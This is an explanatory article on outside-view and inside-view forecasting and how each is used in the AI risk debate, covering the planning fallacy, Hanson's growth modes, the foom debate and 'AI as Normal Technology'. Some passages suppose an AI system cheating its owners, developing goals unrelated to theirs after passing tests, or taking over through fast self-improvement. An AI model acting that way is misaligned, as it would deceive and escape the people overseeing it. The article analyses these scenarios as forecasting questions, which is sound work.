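# Outside-view reference classes and inside-view models in the AI risk debate

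## What the outside view and the inside view are

The outside view and the inside view are two ways of making a forecast. Someone who takes the outside view looks up how similar cases turned out and expects the new case to go about the same way. Someone who takes the inside view studies the plan, parts and causes of the new case itself and works out from them how it will go. The distinction comes from psychology, where researchers used it to explain why people finish their work later than they expect. It is now also part of the AI risk debate, which is about whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. There is no record of such catastrophes to count, so people estimating the likelihood of one must reason from something else. Some start from past jumps in economic growth or the spread of earlier technologies,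 while others think AI has no close precedent and reason from how it would work.

### The two definitions

The usual definitions come from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A forecaster taking the inside view concentrates on the case at hand, thinks through "the plan and the obstacles to its completion", and imagines scenarios of how the work will go. The outside view ignores nearly all of those details and "focuses on the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar" in the respects that matter. Those past cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them. If 40 of 100 earlier teams gave up, the base rate of giving up is 40 percent. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reads the 1993 definition in the same narrow way, but he wants people to drop the term because they now use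 it for so much else.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recounts the failure that led him to the distinction. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated the present team a little below average. The team carried on and completed the book eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm and nobody ever used the book.

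Fox had known those histories all along, yet his own written estimate had been about as hopeful as everyone else's. Kahneman thinks the team went wrong by extrapolating from the chapters it had already written, which were easier than the rest and came when commitment was at its peak. The team also had no way to foresee the divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies that followed. Each mishap of this kind is unlikely, but there are a great many of them. If a plan faces twenty independent hazards, each with a 5 percent chance of striking, the chance of escaping them all is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. A planner can rightly judge each hazard improbable and still badly overestimate the chance of avoiding them all. The histories of earlier teams already include the effect of such mishaps, whether or not anyone can name them.

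Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome "surely a fluke" and does not offer the story as proof. He says only that a forecaster can learn roughly where the answer lies from a well-chosen reference class.

### Reference class forecasting, with an example

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, helped turn the idea into an official procedure for British transport planning. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference class forecasting in three steps. For example, planners might estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million.

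1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects. It must be broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the projects to be truly comparable. For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class. Of those roads, 40 percent had a cost overrun of at most 10 percent, and 80 percent had an overrun of at most 32 percent.
3. Place the new project in the distribution. Planners who will accept a 20 percent risk of going over budget add 32 percent, which makes £132 million. If they will live with an even chance, they add 15 percent and budget £115 million.

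Planners using this procedure don't consider the soil, the route or the contractor. Flyvbjerg lets them use a smaller addition only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the earlier roads. A feeling that this road is different does not count. Planners use judgment mostly to choose the reference class, which is fairly easy for roads because many have been finished and hardly anyone disputes which ones belong in the class.

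### The planning-fallacy experiments

Much of the outside view's standing comes from research on the planning fallacy, the confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, even though one knows that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, began with 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days. They took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by their own best estimate. When the researchers asked the students to assume that everything went as badly as it could, the average estimate rose to 48.6 days, and about half the students still took longer than they had predicted.

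Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between the predicted and actual times. The predictions students made by thinking about their own theses were therefore useful for judging who would take longer than whom, but misleading about how long the students would take overall.

In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 74 percent of the thoughts were about the future, nearly all of them plans, and 7 percent were about past experience. The bias disappeared in a further experiment when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. Observers who forecast someone else's finishing time used the past record more without being told to, but they erred in the other direction and expected the work to take longer than it did.

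In the AI debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) retold two later results from the same research group in *Planning Fallacy*. In one study, the researchers asked some people to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and asked others only when they would finish. On average, the first group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the second group four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so planning in detail made the forecast more optimistic but did not make people finish sooner. In the other study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline. Like Fox, they knew enough to make a better forecast but did not use that knowledge.

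### Large projects

Professionals with budgets and engineers also forecast poorly, according to Flyvbjerg's figures. Actual costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail projects, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads, after adjusting for inflation. Rail lines carried, on average, about half the passengers forecast. Cost forecasts did not become more accurate over the 70 years his data covered. Errors caused by poor data or crude models should fall on both sides of zero and shrink as methods improve, but Flyvbjerg did not find that pattern.

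Flyvbjerg attributes cost overruns partly to optimism and partly to deceit. Cities compete for national funds, and some planners deliberately understate costs to win them. The overruns are therefore weaker evidence about the inside view than they seem, because some forecasters knew their estimates were too low. A forecaster who works from the actual costs of completed projects corrects for both causes without having to separate them.

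The method was first used in practice in October 2004, for a planned second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had taken a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Ove Arup, the consultants who reviewed the plan, instead added 57 percent to the base cost, based on past rail projects. This gave a budget of £400 million, which they estimated had an 80 percent chance of being enough.

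None of the several hundred transport forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his co-workers had reviewed was a reference class forecast, so their data show how badly the ordinary method did but can't be used to compare the two methods. In a later summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Roger Buehler writes that reference class forecasting has improved forecasts for large construction projects and may help with personal ones. Flyvbjerg himself says that a forecast from past cases can miss an outcome more extreme than anything in the record, and that a good reference class is harder to find for "new and unfamiliar technologies". People who forecast AI have to take both limits into account, though motorway planners can mostly ignore them.

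### Starting from the base rate and adjusting

A forecaster should still use the details of the case. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting tournaments, recommends starting from a base rate and then adjusting it for those details. His best-known subjects, superforecasters, are generalists with a verified record of high accuracy in such tournaments. They combine the two views, according to You On AI's *Inside View and Outside View*. Kahneman illustrates the same rule with a guess about a woman's height. If you know only that she lives in New York City, you should guess the average height of women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high-school basketball team, you should adjust your guess somewhat upward from that average. Similarly, Fox's remark that the textbook team was slightly below average called for a forecast slightly worse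 than the baseline of seven to ten years and a 40 percent chance of failure.

The rule sets the order of the steps but not how far to adjust. In the experiments, a small adjustment or none would have worked well, for fairly clear reasons. There were many past cases, and the new case was much like them: another essay by the same student, or another road. The students also got quick feedback, learning within weeks whether they had been right. Roads take years, but Flyvbjerg had a large stock of finished ones. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, compares such forecasts to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already yielded a great many similar balls. When there are fewer past cases, or it is unclear whether the new case belongs with them, the experiments offer much less guidance on how far to trust the average.

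### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the 2008 debate

The two people most closely associated with this question in AI are Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They debated in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. The institute later published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Their main subject was "foom", a very fast, local rise in one AI system's abilities through self-improvement. Each improvement would make the system better at improving itself, and it would soon be far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected something like this. Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, without one system getting far ahead of the rest.

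Hanson had already applied the psychologists' terms to the debate in June 2008. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) opens with Kahneman and Lovallo's definitions and complains that nearly everyone writing on the subject takes an inside view. He concluded from past transitions to faster growth that the next one would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He also told readers to expect excuses for why this case was an exception. That warning was awkward to apply to Yudkowsky, who a year earlier had been urging people to trust the outside view over their own plans. Yudkowsky accepted the experiments on shopping and essays but denied that they apply to self-improving AI.

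Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2010 essay, Hanson called the difference between the outside and inside views a continuum. Toward the outside end, he wrote, people reason from surface features whose value is widely known, and toward the inside end they use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He added that his case against foom had never rested on the growth record alone. In much of it, he questioned whether Yudkowsky's concepts, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", were the right ones to reason with.

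Such people may go on disagreeing about AI risk because they use different methods or because they hold different beliefs about AI itself. If the trouble is method, agreeing on a reference class, or on how far to trust one, should bring their forecasts closer together. But Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about AI itself, including how far one AI project could get ahead before others caught up, and two people who agree to start from a base rate can still disagree about that.

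## Robin Hanson's case from past growth transitions

Hanson thinks the world economy, and whatever came before it, has mostly grown at a steady rate, with a few rare transitions to much faster growth, such as those brought by farming and industry. These transitions are his reference class. He expects the next one to resemble them in how much growth speeds up, how long after the previous one it comes, and who gains from it. This gives him an unusual position in the AI debate. He forecasts an economy that doubles in weeks or months, with AI as the most likely cause, but he gives almost no chance to one AI system suddenly taking over the world.

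### The growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) models world output over two million years. The economic historian Brad De Long had already estimated output back to one million BC from population estimates. For most of that time people lived close to subsistence, so total output rose and fell with population. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer population estimates, which left him with 54 data points. David Roodman, writing for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, credits Hanson as the first to study output rather than population over so long a span.

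To these points Hanson fitted a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. The simplest version adds the modes together:

W(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + A₃ · 2^(t/T₃) + …

W is world output after t years, each T is the doubling time of one mode, and each A is that mode's size at the start. A mode with a tiny A and a short T has no visible effect for a very long time and then overtakes all the others. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that this implies the growth behind the industrial revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors and took two million years to become noticeable.

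Hanson's own reading is less literal. Fast-growing processes are common, but they nearly always slow down when they reach limits set by the size of the whole economy. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything starts to grow at its pace. Such a process may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why it didn't start earlier.

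The table combines the rounded starting dates that Hanson used in 2008 with doubling times from the 2000 revision.

| Mode | What grew | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains | The largest animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years | | 16 |
| Hunting | World output | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 9 |
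| Farming | World output | 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 or 8 |
| Industry | World output | 200 years ago | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson admits that brain size and economic output aren't directly comparable. He includes brain size as a forerunner because a human economy couldn't begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

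### Working out the next doubling time

Hanson gave the simplest form of the calculation in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. ("Singularity" is his word for any transition of this kind.) World output now doubles about every 15 years, or 5,480 days. If the next transition speeds growth up by a factor of 250, as farming did, output would double about every 22 days. If it speeds growth up by only a factor of 60, as industry did, output would double about every 91 days. Even at the slower rate, output would grow sixteenfold in a year, compared with about 5 percent at present.

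Yet Hanson gives a range of a week to a month in the IEEE Spectrum article, and he repeated it in *Outside View of Singularity* the same month. He doesn't show how he calculated it, but starting from the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier paper, instead of 15 years, gives roughly that range, about 9 to 38 days.

A plain sum of growth modes makes each transition fairly abrupt, but the industrial revolution was slow. Hanson therefore also tried combining an old mode x and a new mode y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which economists call constant elasticity of substitution. When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a gives a sharper switch, and an a close to zero gives a very gradual one. The best fit had an a of 2.4 for the switch to farming and only 0.094 for the switch to industry. On that fit, the switch to industry is still under way, and the economy's doubling time will fall from today's 15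 years to 6.3. Growth would then be 144 times faster than under farming, in line with the earlier speed-ups of 152 and 246. If the next mode brought a speed-up of 144, 152 or 246, the doubling time would fall to 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks. Hanson prefers this version and called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The plain sum fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, but it produces quite different forecasts. It can reproduce the slow industrial revolution only by splitting it into a 58-year mode that takes over in 1730 and a 15-year mode that takes over in 1903. The past speed-ups then include two small ones, of about 15 and 4 times, so the next doubling time could be about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. Hanson first announced the idea in a June 1998 message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, which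 gave a similarly wide range of one month to four years. The forecast therefore shifts from weeks to years depending on whether one counts the industrial revolution as one jump or two, and the data barely favour either choice.

Hanson assumes that each speed-up is a fresh draw from one unchanging distribution. Even on that assumption, the precision of the preferred version is misleading. The next speed-up is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four, so the chance that it falls between the smallest and largest of the three past ones is only one half. If brains are excluded, there are two past speed-ups and the chance drops to one third.

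We can test Hanson's rule on the last transition. Suppose someone in 1700 had known that output doubled every 900 years and that farming had once made growth 250 times faster. The rule would have given them a new doubling time of 3.6 years, or about six years if they had used the jump from brains to hunting. The actual figure was about 15 years, so they would have been wrong by a factor of between two and a half and four, compared with a factor of 60 if they had expected the old rate to continue. This comparison slightly favours the rule because it assumes that a transition was coming. Still, it supports Hanson's remark that forecasts like his would have seemed just as fantastic before the earlier transitions.

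### Why another transition might be overdue

Hanson measures the length of an era in doublings of output, since eras measured in years have become drastically shorter. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven under farming, and by 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, the next transition is overdue. The preferred version of the model dates it to 1976 or 1996, depending on which of the two earlier eras is used for comparison. Only a comparison with the era of brain growth, in which brain size doubled 16 times, gives a date still in the future, 2072. The IEEE Spectrum article gives a date of about 2075.

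Those last dates depend on growth accelerating toward the 6.3-year doubling time. At 15 years each, the six doublings still needed in 2008 would have taken until nearly 2100. So far growth hasn't accelerated. In the preferred version, the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020, which implies that output should by then have been doubling about every twelve and a half years. Roodman reports that it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is slower than the 15-year doubling time Hanson started from. That makes the 6.3-year figure hard to defend, along with the forecast of one or two weeks that Hanson based on it. The range of three weeks to three months doesn't depend on that figure.

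"Overdue" is also only one of several answers in Hanson's paper. With the plain sum, the dates are 1963, 2032 and 2066, or 2162 by comparison with brains. When he counted only the doublings of a mode's own output while it dominated, the preferred version's dates moved to 2067, 2075 and 2120. Most of the dates fall in this century, so "within a century or so" is better supported than "overdue". But two human eras are weak evidence of how long a third will last.

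### How good the record is

The figures for the hunting era rest on very little data. In the paper, Hanson had two population estimates for nearly the whole era: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and about half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which he entered as 750,000 BC. He treats steady exponential growth over the period as a fact, but the geneticists and anthropologists who supplied the first estimate said only that they could not reject it. Roodman says we "quickly lose certainty" about population and living standards as we look back. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson himself describes the data on animals, foragers and early farmers as "pretty poor".

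The effect on the forecast depends on the kind of error. A tenfold error in the starting population changes the forecast by less than a factor of two, because a tenfold difference in population is only about 3.3 doublings. Growing from 10,000 people to 4 million over two million years takes 8.6 doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. If the era instead began with 100,000 people, there were only 5.3 doublings, each lasting about 376,000 years. Farming would then have sped growth up by a factor of about 420, and the forecast for the next doubling time would be 13 days instead of 22.

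A mistake about the number of transitions would weaken Hanson's case more. Many archaeologists once believed that human behaviour went through a revolution about 50,000 years ago. If growth jumped then, Hanson's list omits a transition and his speed-ups are wrong. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he treats this as a test of his model, in which growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He cites newer finds in his favour, including stone-pointed spears made 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artifacts typical of much later villages.

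The finds count against a sudden revolution, but we can infer little from spears and villages about how fast output grew. The finds are also somewhat at odds with the paper, whose best-fitting model had a sharp transition to farming and a gradual one to industry.

Hanson also tested both versions of the model by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting how much output would grow by 2000. The plain sum gave a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. His preferred version gave 22, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry at 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his estimates of timing are less reliable than those of growth rates. But the data up to 1900 already included the industrial mode, so the test shows only that the model can follow a transition in progress, not that anyone could have used it to foresee one.

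Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who has written at length about the economic effects of AI, sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but in *A note on historical economic growth* he still finds Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. Roodman prefers to fit the same history with a single accelerating curve. Yudkowsky objects that the causes of growth would change too much for the past pattern to hold, and Hanson answers that the economics of growth shows which features of past transitions are relevant.

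Hanson is less confident than the dramatic numbers suggest. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series didn't continue, and Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. He described long-term trends as suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so". The opening of the magazine article says he "expects" a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that the last draft he had sent said only that a change "may" come and might be just as dramatic.

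### Why AI would be the cause

The growth record can't be used to identify what will cause the next transition. Hanson's reasons for expecting it to be AI come from economic theory. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he argues that an improvement in one small part of the economy can't change the growth of the whole, and in rich countries farming, mining, energy and transport are each only a few percent of the total. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than 10 percent of US output. But about two thirds of income goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything.

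He gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories can turn out machine workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, and this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of those workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. And with more computers in use, people would find more ways to improve them. In 2008 he expected the machines to be emulations, copies of individual human brains running on computers, and he had little hope that programmers could write intelligence by hand.

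This part of his argument is an inside view. Hanson needs both kinds of reasoning to make a forecast about AI. He uses the past transitions to estimate how fast the new economy might grow, and the theory of labour to explain why machines would cause that growth.

### First movers

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson also uses these transitions to draw an inference about inequality. Those who adopt a new growth mode early gain an advantage, but he thinks this advantage has shrunk with each transition. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, farmers displaced many hunters, and other nations soon followed the first to industrialize. He offers three possible reasons for the decline.

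Fewer generations now fit into a doubling time. If a pioneer's lead lasts for some fixed share of a doubling time, until others find similar innovations, then it also spans fewer generations than it once did. At 25 years to a generation, the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations to double, which gave a successful lineage plenty of time to replace its competitors. The farming economy took 36 generations to double, and the industrial economy takes less than one.

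Better sharing of information also helps latecomers. When lineages can't learn from each other, a useful discovery spreads mainly because the descendants of those who have it crowd out everyone else. Once others can copy the discovery, it can spread without displacing anyone.

The remaining reason is interdependence, which makes it harder for competitors who trade with and rely on one another to displace each other. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe. Hanson thinks Western Europe as a whole was the unit that industrialised, and it gained much more relative to outsiders. As larger regions come to depend on each other, a small group should find it harder to get far ahead of the rest.

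For these reasons Hanson expects only moderate inequality and no basement takeover, though he does not doubt that AI could transform everything.

Hanson has much less evidence for the trend than for the growth rates. He doesn't measure the first mover's advantage, but describes it in words for three transitions. The most recent transition is ambiguous, because Britain's advantage over France was small while Western Europe's advantage over the peoples it colonised was enormous.

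The reasons may also not apply to AI. Hanson concedes that the argument from generations is sensitive to changes in generation time, and a computer can copy a program in minutes, so a three-week doubling time could contain thousands of AI generations. He regards the other two trends as fairly robust. A commenter on the post disagreed about information, arguing that outsiders could usually work out how a farm or factory did things, but a company that keeps its code on its own server can hide how its AI works.

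Hanson's case depends heavily on the assumption that a pioneer's lead shrinks along with the doubling time. Suppose one project starts out a thousandth the size of the rest of the world economy and doubles every month, while everyone else keeps growing at the old rate. If competitors catch up after half a doubling time, about two weeks, the project has grown by about 40 percent, too little to cause concern. If they take six months, it has grown 64-fold, to about 6 percent of the size of the rest of the economy. If they take twelve months, it is nearly four times as large as the rest. We can't infer from past transitions which of these cases is most realistic, because imitators then lived and worked at the speed of the old economy and had centuries to catch up.

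In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson himself expects "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects" as investors scan and copy a few exceptionally productive people. The population of machines might consist of trillions of copies of a handful of minds. Many competing owners could hold the copies, so this doesn't contradict his forecast outright. Great inequality among minds can go together with moderate inequality among firms or nations.

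During the 2008 debate, Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he estimated that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Hanson's figure can't come from the growth record alone. If the old series has at least a one-in-four chance of breaking down, his figure requires the chance of a sudden takeover to be below 4 percent even if the series breaks down. To support that, he relies on what economists have learned about innovation, above all that single innovations are nearly always small compared with the economy around them.

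### The 2023 restatement

Hanson returned to the argument in *AI Risk Again* in March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. If past trends continue, he expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries. It would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster. He again considers AI the most likely cause. He adds that a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months, and that another transition, to an even faster growth mode, might follow within a year or two.

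Some of Hanson's estimates are now milder than in 2008. He then called the next transition "perhaps overdue" and said it would be substantially overdue in a century, but he now says it might take a few centuries to arrive. His new doubling time of a few months is closer to 15 years divided by 60, which is three months. He also now expects the transition to last about a decade instead of "a few years at most". This change matters more for safety, because he thinks a decade is plenty of time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal an AI whose goals have gone wrong.

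The record supports the shorter time at least as well. In his account, the change to farming took about 95,000 years, or 42 percent of a hunting-era doubling time, and the main change to industry took about 300 years, or a third of a farming-era doubling time. The same shares of a 15-year doubling time come to five or six years. Most of the growth would also come near the end. In 2008 he calculated that if the economy changed as gradually as it did in the industrial revolution, it would take three years from the first noticeable departure from the old growth rate to reach annual doubling, and might then grow a millionfold in the next two years.

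Testing may also fail to catch problems in time. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply posted the same year, mentions Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two of the worst security flaws in the internet's history. Heartbleed sat in a widely used encryption library for about two years before anyone found it, and Log4Shell went unnoticed for about seven, though neither was deliberately hidden. A decade might be enough to notice a badly behaved AI, but the history of software testing doesn't guarantee it.

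Hanson now argued against a local takeover mainly by listing what it would require. One venture would have to find an extraordinarily powerful innovation and keep everyone else from using it. Its system would have to outdo humans in nearly every important area, manage its own enormous internal coordination and have plans of its own. The system's behaviour would also have to become almost entirely unrelated to its owners' goals, after matching them in earlier tests. Hanson accepted that this was logically possible but complained that people gave it far too much credence. He also granted that a single innovation probably lay behind each of the human, farming and industrial revolutions. But he said that those were the three biggest innovations in history, and that each time large parts of the existing world took off together.

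That last claim is hard to apply to the origin of humans, when the population of one ape lineage began to grow much faster and the others did not. It fits the rise of farming better, and the rise of industry best.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also asks how to decide when a growth trend applies. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York could kill all of humanity, people would reason from the physics of the explosion before deciding whether economic trends were relevant. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic called his use of historical rates arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating them. A forecast needs some number for how quickly one AI could pull ahead, and his is at least based on past events. The critic believed that simple designs for vastly capable AI exist and saw no reason why the path to the first one should be long. Agreeing on a reference class wouldn't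 resolve this disagreement, because it is about AI itself.

Even if Hanson is right that no single AI takes over, humans could still fare well or badly. He expects AI ventures to cheat their human owners somewhat, as managers now take extra benefits at shareholders' expense, and thinks people could tolerate two or four times the present losses while the economy grows fast. A venture would occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each venture would be only a small part of the world. He thinks it is too early to put much effort into the problem, because people will understand it better once they have real systems to study, as he had also told AI Impacts in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019).

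Hanson was blunter about wages in the 2008 article, writing that they could fall too low for most people to live on, which would leave those people dependent on income from property. Geoff Nielsen, the host of Info-Tech's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, introduces him as someone who thinks AI will inevitably replace humans at work and "almost certainly as a species".

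## Economists' case from how earlier technologies spread

Hanson's growth modes point to an economy that doubles within weeks or months. Most economists who look to history for guidance on AI expect much slower change, because they compare AI with electricity, cars and computers. These are general-purpose technologies, which have many uses and raise productivity throughout the economy, but each took decades to do so. If AI is like them, it could eventually transform the economy but have little effect on measured growth for years.

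### The example of electricity

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Buteau, summarizing David's work in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, reports that factories took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to get halfway to full electrification. Productivity growth then sped up by about five percentage points in the 1920s.

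The motors themselves had worked well long before that. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes a passage from David saying that it was unprofitable to replace usable factories that ran on water or steam. Owners who did switch often replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, so that managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building.

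David published this comparison in 1990, when companies had been buying computers for years with little visible effect on productivity. It suggested that the gains would come late, and American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s. The economist Paul Krugman credits the electrification example with helping people predict the delayed gains, but he thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom from computers ended disappointingly early. Someone relying on electrification alone could have predicted the delay but not how soon the gains would fade.

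Gradual change can still be brutal for the workers it affects. In an article urging caution about extreme predictions for AI, the IMF (2025) recounts how handloom weavers in the first industrial revolution worked 18-hour days and barely survived as power looms took over their trade and their wages collapsed.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this argument to AI most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

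They distinguish AI methods, applications and adoption, each of which moves at its own pace. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they also divide adoption in two, which makes four stages:

1. Invention: researchers develop a new capability, such as large language models.
2. Innovation: companies turn the capability into a product, such as an AI code editor.
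3. Early adoption: people learn what the product is good for and change how they work.
4. Adaptation: organisations, laws and norms change to make full use of it.

Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. An AI travel agent that books the right destination nine times out of ten is capable of the job, but customers would not accept it. Mistakes matter more in hospitals and on roads. A 2025 Prospect article on the essay mentions tools for detecting sepsis and the unusual situations that self-driving cars must handle. Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to act together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

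Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the common belief that people are adopting AI unusually fast. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In 2024, 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

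These figures support the claim that having access to a tool is different from using it, but they cover only the first few years. The last figure also shows that a barrier to use can disappear quickly. Use of thinking models rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically, so users didn't have to learn anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is only partly an outside view. They explain why earlier technologies spread slowly and argue that the same causes will slow AI, rather than calculating an average delay from past cases. This improves on a bare comparison with electricity because one can check whether those causes are present. But it also makes the forecast depend on claims about AI itself, above all that better models cannot remove those causes. They call their forecast the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

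### What slow adoption implies for risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a lab develops it, so companies, governments and individuals have many opportunities to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single control, such as restricting who may have the most capable models. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

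However, the slow spread of electricity is not their main reason for expecting people to stay in control. They describe their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. On safety, they argue that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that match human ones. They think this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Adoption statistics can't settle that judgement, because it is about AI and the means of controlling it.

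The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the dangers. In a May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they pointed out that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital may need years to change its procedures around an AI tool, while a criminal can start using it the same day. They think the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares. The slow, forty-year electrification of factories is therefore fairly good evidence about AI's effects on jobs and growth but poor evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

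### The reply from "AI 2027"

In June 2025, Narayanan debated Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*. That scenario, published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, has AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside its own lab. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on a long back-and-forth between research and real-world use.

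The lab scenario is a powerful reply because it is compatible with everything David found about electricity. Electrification was slow because thousands of factory owners each had to decide that rebuilding was worth it. A lab that uses its own AI for AI research is a single adopter that built the tool, badly wants the results and needs hardly anyone's permission. If each system helps to build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement, the slow stages might begin only after a vastly capable system exists.

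Narayanan and Kapoor answer that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence. They argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. In September 2025 they also thought researchers were nowhere close to such self-improvement, a judgement that could quickly go out of date. They admit that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. If the thesis is wrong, they expect all of it to be wrong.

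A lab probably needs the outside world more for some abilities than for others. It can test a program in seconds, but it needs hospitals to find out whether a medical tool helps patients. A lab might therefore get very far in programming and AI research while making slow progress elsewhere. People who agree on the history of electrification could still disagree about whether that would be enough for the events in *AI 2027*, because the answer depends on facts about AI.

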